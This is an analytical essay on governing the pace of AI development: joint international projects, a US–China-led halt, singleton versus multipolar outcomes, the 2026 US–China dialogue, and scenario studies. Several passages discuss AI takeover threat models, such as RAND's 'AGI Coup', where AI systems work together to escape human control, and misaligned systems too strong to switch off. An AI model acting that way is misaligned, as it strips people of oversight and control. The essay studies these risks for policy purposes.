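The founders' vote would matter more to the allies than the size of their shares. Companies could buy shares in the project, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass the two-thirds test alone. Only the founders' vote, in which any four of the nine could block a decision, would then restrain it. Forethought includes this vote in its summary of the plan but omits it from the draft treaty, where it would be most needed.

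The pace of development would depend on a scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for building more capable models. The policy would need two thirds of members' votes. Members could also physically stop the project, because half of its data centres would be outside the United States and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches.

The founders would also divide the encrypted weights so that no country could use a stored copy alone. They could use Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key to the weights is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country knows one other point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two countries could find the key together, but one country alone would learn nothing about it. A more complicated curve would require more countries to combine their points. The project would still have to decrypt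 the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled the machines then might copy them.

Forethought admits that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches. It suggests instead that each founder could own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy only its own. An ally could then slow the project but not stop it.

Countries outside the project would get a share of its profits, the right to buy its AI services, and a promise that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to stay below the training limit and not attack members. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

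This is a poor offer for China. Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would be divided equally among countries and half by population. With about 17 per cent of the world's people, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project. It could buy more, but the American majority would remain. Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier, so their government would give up a real chance of catching up.

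The United States would also need a reason to accept limits on its control. Forethought suggests that allies could offer money, scientists and priority in chip supplies, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Washington would take such threats more seriously if it believed an intelligence explosion was near, but Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In June 2026 the United States refused even a British request for an exemption from its order, so it seems far from giving allies a veto over its best models.

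Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent, because the United States agreed to reduce its share of the votes. It had about 61 per cent when the organisation began under interim rules in 1964, and accepted a cap of 40 per cent under the permanent agreement of 1973. Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, lasting until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. But the United States would have much less reason to accept a smaller vote later if the project's AI gave it the means to ignore its partners, which satellites did not.

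Forethought has become less sure that an international project is desirable. It now thinks that an intelligence explosion based on software alone might be fairly mild, and that companies might solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

### A halt led by the United States and China

A joint project would slow AI so that its members could build superintelligence more carefully. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want nobody to build it until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. They believe AI developers are not on course to solve alignment in time.

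Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. They estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone, before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, another might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join, in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses. States that refused to join would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary.

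The agreement would set limits on the amount of computation in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The ban would begin at 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the size of the largest training runs of 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the ban's threshold, but about a week to pass the lower threshold for monitoring. A small laboratory could therefore evade monitoring but would struggle to train a banned model in secret.

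Limits on computing power would not be enough if methods kept improving. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, in about four and a half years a model trained with 10^24 operations would match today's models trained with 10^26. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence and using interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

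Governments would start by locating the world's AI chips through sales records, intelligence work and patterns of electricity use. They would track new chips from the factory onward. Until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the chips, inspectors stationed in large data centres would check whether each centre was training new models or running existing ones.

Checking for training might not be enough either. Today's models can already do some AI research, so a data centre that only ran existing models could use thousands of copies to research banned methods. To catch this, inspectors would have to see what the models were doing, which would expose far more commercial and military secrets.

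Scher and colleagues concede that their plan lacks political support and would sacrifice benefits of AI, give up the American lead, hurt the industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule. As with the Baruch Plan, each side would want the other to give way first. The United States would want Chinese data centres opened before it gave up its lead, and China would not want to admit inspectors while American companies could still resume at any time. Scher and colleagues have sketched a version in stages, which might help because each side would risk less at each step.

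The agreement depends on the consent of the two countries most able to break it, which is a better foundation than a lead that China is trying to erase. But most other countries would have no seat on the council, so Ryan's argument about legitimacy also applies.

### Pausing after one side has won

Some supporters of a halt doubt that rivals will agree to one in time. As a fallback, they propose that if one country or coalition gains overwhelming military power, it should stop there rather than build superintelligence. It would have no rival left to race against. It would use the AI it already had to keep the peace and prevent anyone else from building stronger AI.

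A developer might be able to trust an AI system to keep the peace long before it could trust the same system to create superintelligence. An AI that enforces a few fixed rules needs to be loyal and reasonably sensible, and many copies of a system no cleverer than a capable person might be enough. An AI that designs its own successor has to pass on its makers' intentions, and so does each later generation, including ones that people cannot understand. A mistake in any generation could undo the success of all the earlier ones.

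The resulting order would be a singleton (a single world power), though countries might keep their own laws and governments. One version of the proposal sets dates in advance, with AI development resuming after about a century, so that a pause doesn't become permanent stagnation.

Critics think a pause at this point would come too late. The winner would need AI able to defeat or disarm a nuclear power, and such a system would probably understand its own situation very well and be able to act without supervision. If it had the wrong goals, the danger would come before the pause. Enforcing a lasting peace would make the problem worse, because the AI would have to be strong enough that no government could switch it off and restart the race. People would then depend on its goals being right even if they never built anything more capable.

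The winner might also refuse to stop. Its leaders would have just seen their AI obey them and win, contrary to the warnings. The AI might be one of their main advisers, and might recommend building a better AI. If states agreed to stop before anyone won, they would be less tempted to continue, and could avoid a war. Supporters of the fallback accept that an earlier pause would be better, and propose theirs in case that doesn't happen.

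If the follower believed the leader's promise not to build superintelligence after winning, it might have less to fear from the leader's AI during the race. But it would still face a rival that intended to disarm it, so the promise would do little to make defeat acceptable.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

No government has adopted a plan to control the pace of AI together with its main rival. The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI risks, but it involves no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

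The United States and China had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says failed to deliver meaningful progress. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials then discussed AI during trade talks in September.

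Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a formal dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", by which it means AI in general. China's state news agency, Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

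The governments left the purpose of the incident channel vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. As of mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

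On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the US and China to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them would help any later agreement, because the two governments could not enforce a common safety standard if they tested for different things.

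Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

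It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, though officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange.

The leaders still disagree about common rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A council with power over American training runs would be global governance, so the administration's position rules out both the halt that Scher and colleagues propose and Ryan's United Nations body.

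American policy is closest to Anthropic's plan. Washington announced its November chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

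## Whether one centre of AI power or several is safer

Plans for setting the pace of AI differ in how many powerful actors they would leave. A pause after victory would leave one, while a halt led by the United States and China would leave at least two that could check each other. A single power could prevent everyone else from racing to build dangerous AI or going to war over it, but nobody could stop that power if it was cruel or mistaken.

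### What one centre could prevent

A developer with no rivals has less reason to skip safety precautions. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lone team would take every precaution, because it would win however slowly it worked.

A world government would also end wars between states, though not necessarily civil wars. By common estimates, the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed at least 20 million people within the Chinese empire. A world power with loyal AI soldiers might prevent rebellions on that scale, but it could also put down justified ones.

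Nick Bostrom gives another reason for stronger central authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world changes how it governs itself. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, he defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people.

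Bostrom says the world today is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every crime, and they have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would want to cause mass destruction.

His best-known example is "easy nukes". Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, and one person in 100 million wanted to. The world would have about 80 would-be bombers. If the police had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of them, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

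$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%$$

To bring this below 1 per cent, the police would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each bomber. Every country would need police that good, because bombers could move to the country with the worst police. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them did would be 14 per cent. A world authority could impose the standard everywhere.

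Other dangerous inventions would require cooperation between governments more than better policing. For example, a new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, or a profitable industrial process might do terrible harm to the rest of the world.

The hypothesis does not show that such an invention is coming. Hanson (2018), responding to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. A government that could stop 99.99 per cent of bombers could probably also find nearly all its peaceful opponents. Policing effective enough to protect people from easy nukes would therefore leave them with few defences against a tyrant.

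### Competition that nobody controls

Several centres of power could also harm people without any of them intending it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In each story, humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it would continue in much the same way if other companies took over the same roles. He gives wars and economies as familiar examples.

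Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other hands those decisions to AI and grows by 8 per cent. After 30 years, the first country produces only 30 per cent of their combined output. Its government may then feel forced to copy its rival, even if voters in both countries would have preferred to keep people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that competition will weaken human influence over governments as well as companies.

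One objection is that an automated company could join the production web and still use its profits as its shareholders wanted. If every company's AI served its owners faithfully, it is unclear why the owners would end up powerless. But faithful AI would not protect people who own no shares, or prevent harm such as pollution that no single company has a reason to stop.

A single world power could let people keep slower institutions without fear of being overtaken by rivals, but only if its rulers wanted to. A ruler who found human officials slow or disloyal might replace them with AI even if he had no competitors.

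### What several centres could protect

Dividing power makes it less likely that everyone lives under a bad government. Suppose any government has a 20 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical. Under one world government, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone lives under tyranny. If five independent governments each rule a fifth of humanity, a fifth of people still live under tyranny on average, but the chance that everyone does is $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000.

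Dividing power also lowers the chance that nobody lives under tyranny, from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, but it makes universal tyranny much less likely. This is a good trade if universal tyranny would be permanent, since people in the remaining free countries could shelter refugees and help overthrow tyrants elsewhere.

People's ability to leave also limits what their government can do to them. Around 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and the government stopped the flow only by building the Berlin Wall. The prospect of people leaving would restrain a government less if its AI did most of the work, because the government would lose little when workers left and might even be glad when its critics did.

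Several powers can also try out different values. As an independent country, Britain could ban its slave trade in 1807 while other empires still allowed theirs. If one world government had fixed its laws in 1800, the trade might have continued much longer. But naval dominance then helped Britain spread the reform, as its navy stopped other countries' slave ships and freed about 150,000 people.

### Whether ten AI systems are safer than one

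The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument about superintelligent AI in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They suppose each AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity's ruler is aligned, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

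Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a large number of AI systems, because friendly systems could defend human interests and people might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. They acknowledge that the systems might fight a long war with people as civilian casualties.

With only ten systems, it is uncertain whether any would be friendly. If their chances are independent, at least one is aligned with probability

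$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

This looks much better than 10 per cent, but one aligned system among ten may be unable to protect anyone. The table shows how the chance of a good outcome changes with the number of aligned systems people might need.

| What people need | If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A lone system to be aligned | 10% | 90% |
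| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | Almost 100% |
| At least 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All 10 | Practically 0% | 35% |

If each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, ten systems are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems would be enough to protect people. One or two might be enough if an aligned system could expose the others' plans in time for people to switch them off. If people needed three aligned systems, a lone system would be slightly safer.

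Even with better alignment, one AI system could be safer than several. If any single hostile system could kill everyone, for instance by releasing an engineered disease, a world with ten systems would be safe only if all ten were aligned. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were would be only 35 per cent, so a single system would be much safer.

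The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently. If all ten are either aligned or misaligned together, the chance that at least one is aligned falls to 10 per cent. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance is about 38 per cent.

AI models are likely to share flaws when their developers use similar data and methods, or train them on a rival model's answers. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that one unusual case can make many similar AI agents fail at once. The agents may all confidently give the same wrong answer, and an operator could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Having ten companies in rival countries therefore adds less safety if their models are very similar.

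### RAND's eight futures

Scenario studies help identify dangers that simple models leave out. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) developed eight scenarios from a literature review and 26 expert interviews. They sorted the scenarios by how many actors lead AGI development and by who benefits.

| Who benefits | Several developers in a close race | One leading developer |
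|---|---|---|
| The United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** the allies restrict chips and adopt AGI quickly | **The New '90s:** Washington controls AGI, and rivals are more than a year behind |
| Its adversaries | **Cold War 2:** China draws level and both sides build AI weapons | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI strengthens surveillance and central control in China |
| Neither | **The Wild Frontier:** cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems work together to escape human control |
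| Nobody, because development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty that both powers partly evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China risks war to prevent a lasting American lead |

Both columns contain disasters, so whether a future is safe depends not only on the number of leading developers but also, to a large degree, on the other assumptions. The coalition of democracies does well partly because defences keep up with attacks. In The New '90s, AI helps attackers more than defenders, which gives the US government a reason to keep it under central control. The Wild Frontier occurs because AGI is cheap.

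Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. Their interviewees often raised it, but their scenarios are weak evidence for the claim, because the researchers built them around that factor. They also categorise the scenarios loosely. The AGI Coup scenario counts as a one-actor future, although several companies build the systems that seize power.

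The scenarios were chosen for their potential impact, regardless of how likely they were, and their results were judged mainly by the effect on American power. A future that favours the United States could therefore still be dangerous for everyone else. Mushroom Cloud Computing also shows why comparing only the final outcomes is misleading. A single world power might keep the peace after it had won, but a rival might start a war to stop it from winning.

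Expert judgement in this field can become outdated quickly. RAND's earlier exercise, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (2023), reported a consensus that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, but Chinese public models are now only months behind the best American ones. The exercise also argued that AI lacked the choke points that make nuclear technology controllable, though three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. The experts did better in predicting that China might lead in putting AI to practical use.

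### What happened in 43 simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams may act in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

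Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risks. Existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks and four AI companies, arranged the other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Half of the games took place in Britain and none in China.

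The games often ended with several teams reaching the most advanced AI in the final turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe, which is like needing all ten systems to be aligned. If three teams each have a 70 per cent chance of building a safe system, the chance that all three succeed is only 34 per cent.

Players usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese one. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to prevent it from finishing. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In around a third of the more recent games, China used force against Taiwan over computing power. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

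In a few games, the sides agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each side in secret whether it would cheat, and usually at least one did. No team ever delayed the final deployment because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. When players paused earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems, the results were often better.

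The facilitators became more worried about war over AI as they ran more games. They also came to think that if one AI system was going to dominate, the powers needed an agreement that protected the independence of both democratic and authoritarian governments. Without such an agreement, the side that was behind had a strong reason to attack.

Another set of exercises, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), supports the point about fear. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

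All this is weak evidence about real governments. The same people designed Intelligence Rising, ran it and wrote the study. Only 17 of the 43 games had written reports, and the study gives few exact counts of outcomes. Some of the results also follow from the rules, which assume that one unsafe system makes the game end badly. Teams often finished together because a research breakthrough had become public, and the facilitator had sometimes introduced that breakthrough.

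Most of the players portraying Chinese leaders were probably Europeans or Americans. No player risked losing a real country, and the games ended soon after someone built the most advanced AI. The games are therefore evidence of how informed people expect a race to unfold, but not of whether several AI powers could coexist afterwards.

### An uneven rivalry between the United States and China

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford University, forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" rather than a single winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he expects the United States and China to lead in different areas. American companies would stay ahead in the most advanced models and the services built on them. Chinese companies would sell slightly less advanced technology cheaply around the world and put more AI into factories and machines.

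Kahl sees computing power as the main American advantage. He thinks the best Chinese models are already almost as good as the American ones for many everyday tasks, such as translation and simple programming. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the contest into at least five races. A country could win the race to invent AI but lose the race to use it in its economy or armed forces.

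The evidence so far fits this forecast fairly well. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* also puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. But Kahl expected that US approval of H200 chip sales to China would make an uneven balance more likely, and Beijing has held up most of those imports.

The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks AI matters greatly but doubts that it will bring a decisive strategic advantage. He does not think the AI race has a finish line, and argues that electricity supplies and manufacturing will help determine who benefits. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the American defence think tank CNAS, also argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable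 cost.

These arguments are convincing if AI improves steadily. They would be much weaker during an intelligence explosion, because a country far enough ahead in research might use its AI to catch up in robots and factories too. Its rival could still protect itself if it started with more factories and could expand them quickly.

A world with two AI powers would give other countries some choice. They could side with one power in return for AI, or play the two against each other, according to UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, which summarises an article by Sam Winter-Levy and a co-author. They would lose some independence by siding with one power. Building their own AI would preserve more of it but require far more money and cooperation.

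### Whether several centres would last

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when the first AGI could eliminate the second. Let $A$ be the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack, $D$ the time the second needs to complete a defence, and $L$ how far the second is behind. The first wins if

$$A < L + D$$

Suppose the second system is 90 days behind and needs 30 days to defend itself. It survives only if the attack takes more than 120 days. If both systems take the same time to develop their abilities, the length of that time does not matter, because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

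In one illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. The probabilities they choose imply at least a 92 per cent chance that only one system survives, though this figure is not an estimate. The basic model also assumes that the two systems cannot make a deal, that each gets only one move, and that a completed defence always works.

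The model suits two new AI systems better than two established states. China and Russia long ago built nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so an American AI would have to defeat an important defence that already existed. Cyber defences are more fragile, because a new AI may find flaws that the previous one missed.

Governments could make a balance of power more stable by making their AI industries harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this for the United States, drawing on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. This advice conflicts with the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which relies on each side being able to sabotage the other's projects. Resilience would discourage an early attack, but it would also make a dangerous project harder to stop.

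Theft could also preserve a balance. CNAS doubts that AGI guarantees dominance, but it advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. If both governments could do this, neither would keep a monopoly for long. But CNAS also recommends a scenario exercise on how and when the US could block Chinese work on AGI. If Chinese leaders thought the US was likely to do this, they might strike first.

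Even a fairly stable balance could fail eventually. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that several powers give way to one, and that a world power collapses at the average empire's rate of 0.34 per cent a year. In the very long run, the share of time under one power would be

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.34} \approx 23\%$$

If the world power's rule was permanent, that share would approach 100 per cent, however small the yearly chance of one power taking over. A world with several centres of AI power would then be temporary, though it might last for centuries.

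The yearly chance of one power taking over might shrink towards zero if defence became much easier than attack, or if rivals built AI that enforced a treaty between them. A world with several centres of power could then last as long as one with a single ruler.

### Several powers under one narrow authority

Several powers could get some of the advantages of one centre without having one ruler. They could keep their own laws and governments but give a shared authority control over a few dangers, such as easily made weapons of mass destruction or the development of superintelligence. The authority would prevent a race in those areas, and the powers could still check one another in everything else.

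How well this worked would depend partly on how many powers had to agree before the authority acted. Suppose each power has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a harmful use of the authority, and a 20 per cent chance of refusing to support a necessary one. If their decisions are independent, the risks are as follows:

| Who decides | Chance of allowing a harmful action | Chance of blocking a necessary action |
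|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20% | 20% |
| Two powers, either of which can act | 36% | 4% |
| Two powers that must both agree | 4% | 36% |
| Three powers, two of which must agree | 10% | 10% |
| Five powers, three of which must agree | 6% | 6% |

With two powers, any rule that reduces one risk increases the other. It takes at least three powers to reduce both risks below their level under a single ruler. An authority run only by the United States and China would therefore be prone to deadlock if each had a veto. Other countries could break the deadlock, but they would add little if they always voted with the ally that supplied their AI.

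The dangers of AI could give rivals a reason to set up such an authority. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds in a series of game models that shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for a global security architecture that maintains enough stability among competing actors.

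Both sides would want proof that the authority could not be used to subdue them. A promise would not be enough, for the same reasons an American promise of restraint might not reassure China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to confirm that limits were built into each AI system, which would expose some of a state's most sensitive secrets. The powers would also have to agree on what independence covered, which would be hard while China claims Taiwan and Russia is trying to annex Ukrainian territory.

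The authority would need enough power to stop the United States or China from building forbidden AI systems, but not enough to rule them in other matters. Controlling chip supplies might be safer than commanding an army, because the authority could not conquer a country by withholding chips. But withholding chips would work too slowly against a government that already had enough of them to build the forbidden system. The authority would then need a way to shut down data centres in a nuclear-armed state, and its members would have to trust that nobody could use it against them.
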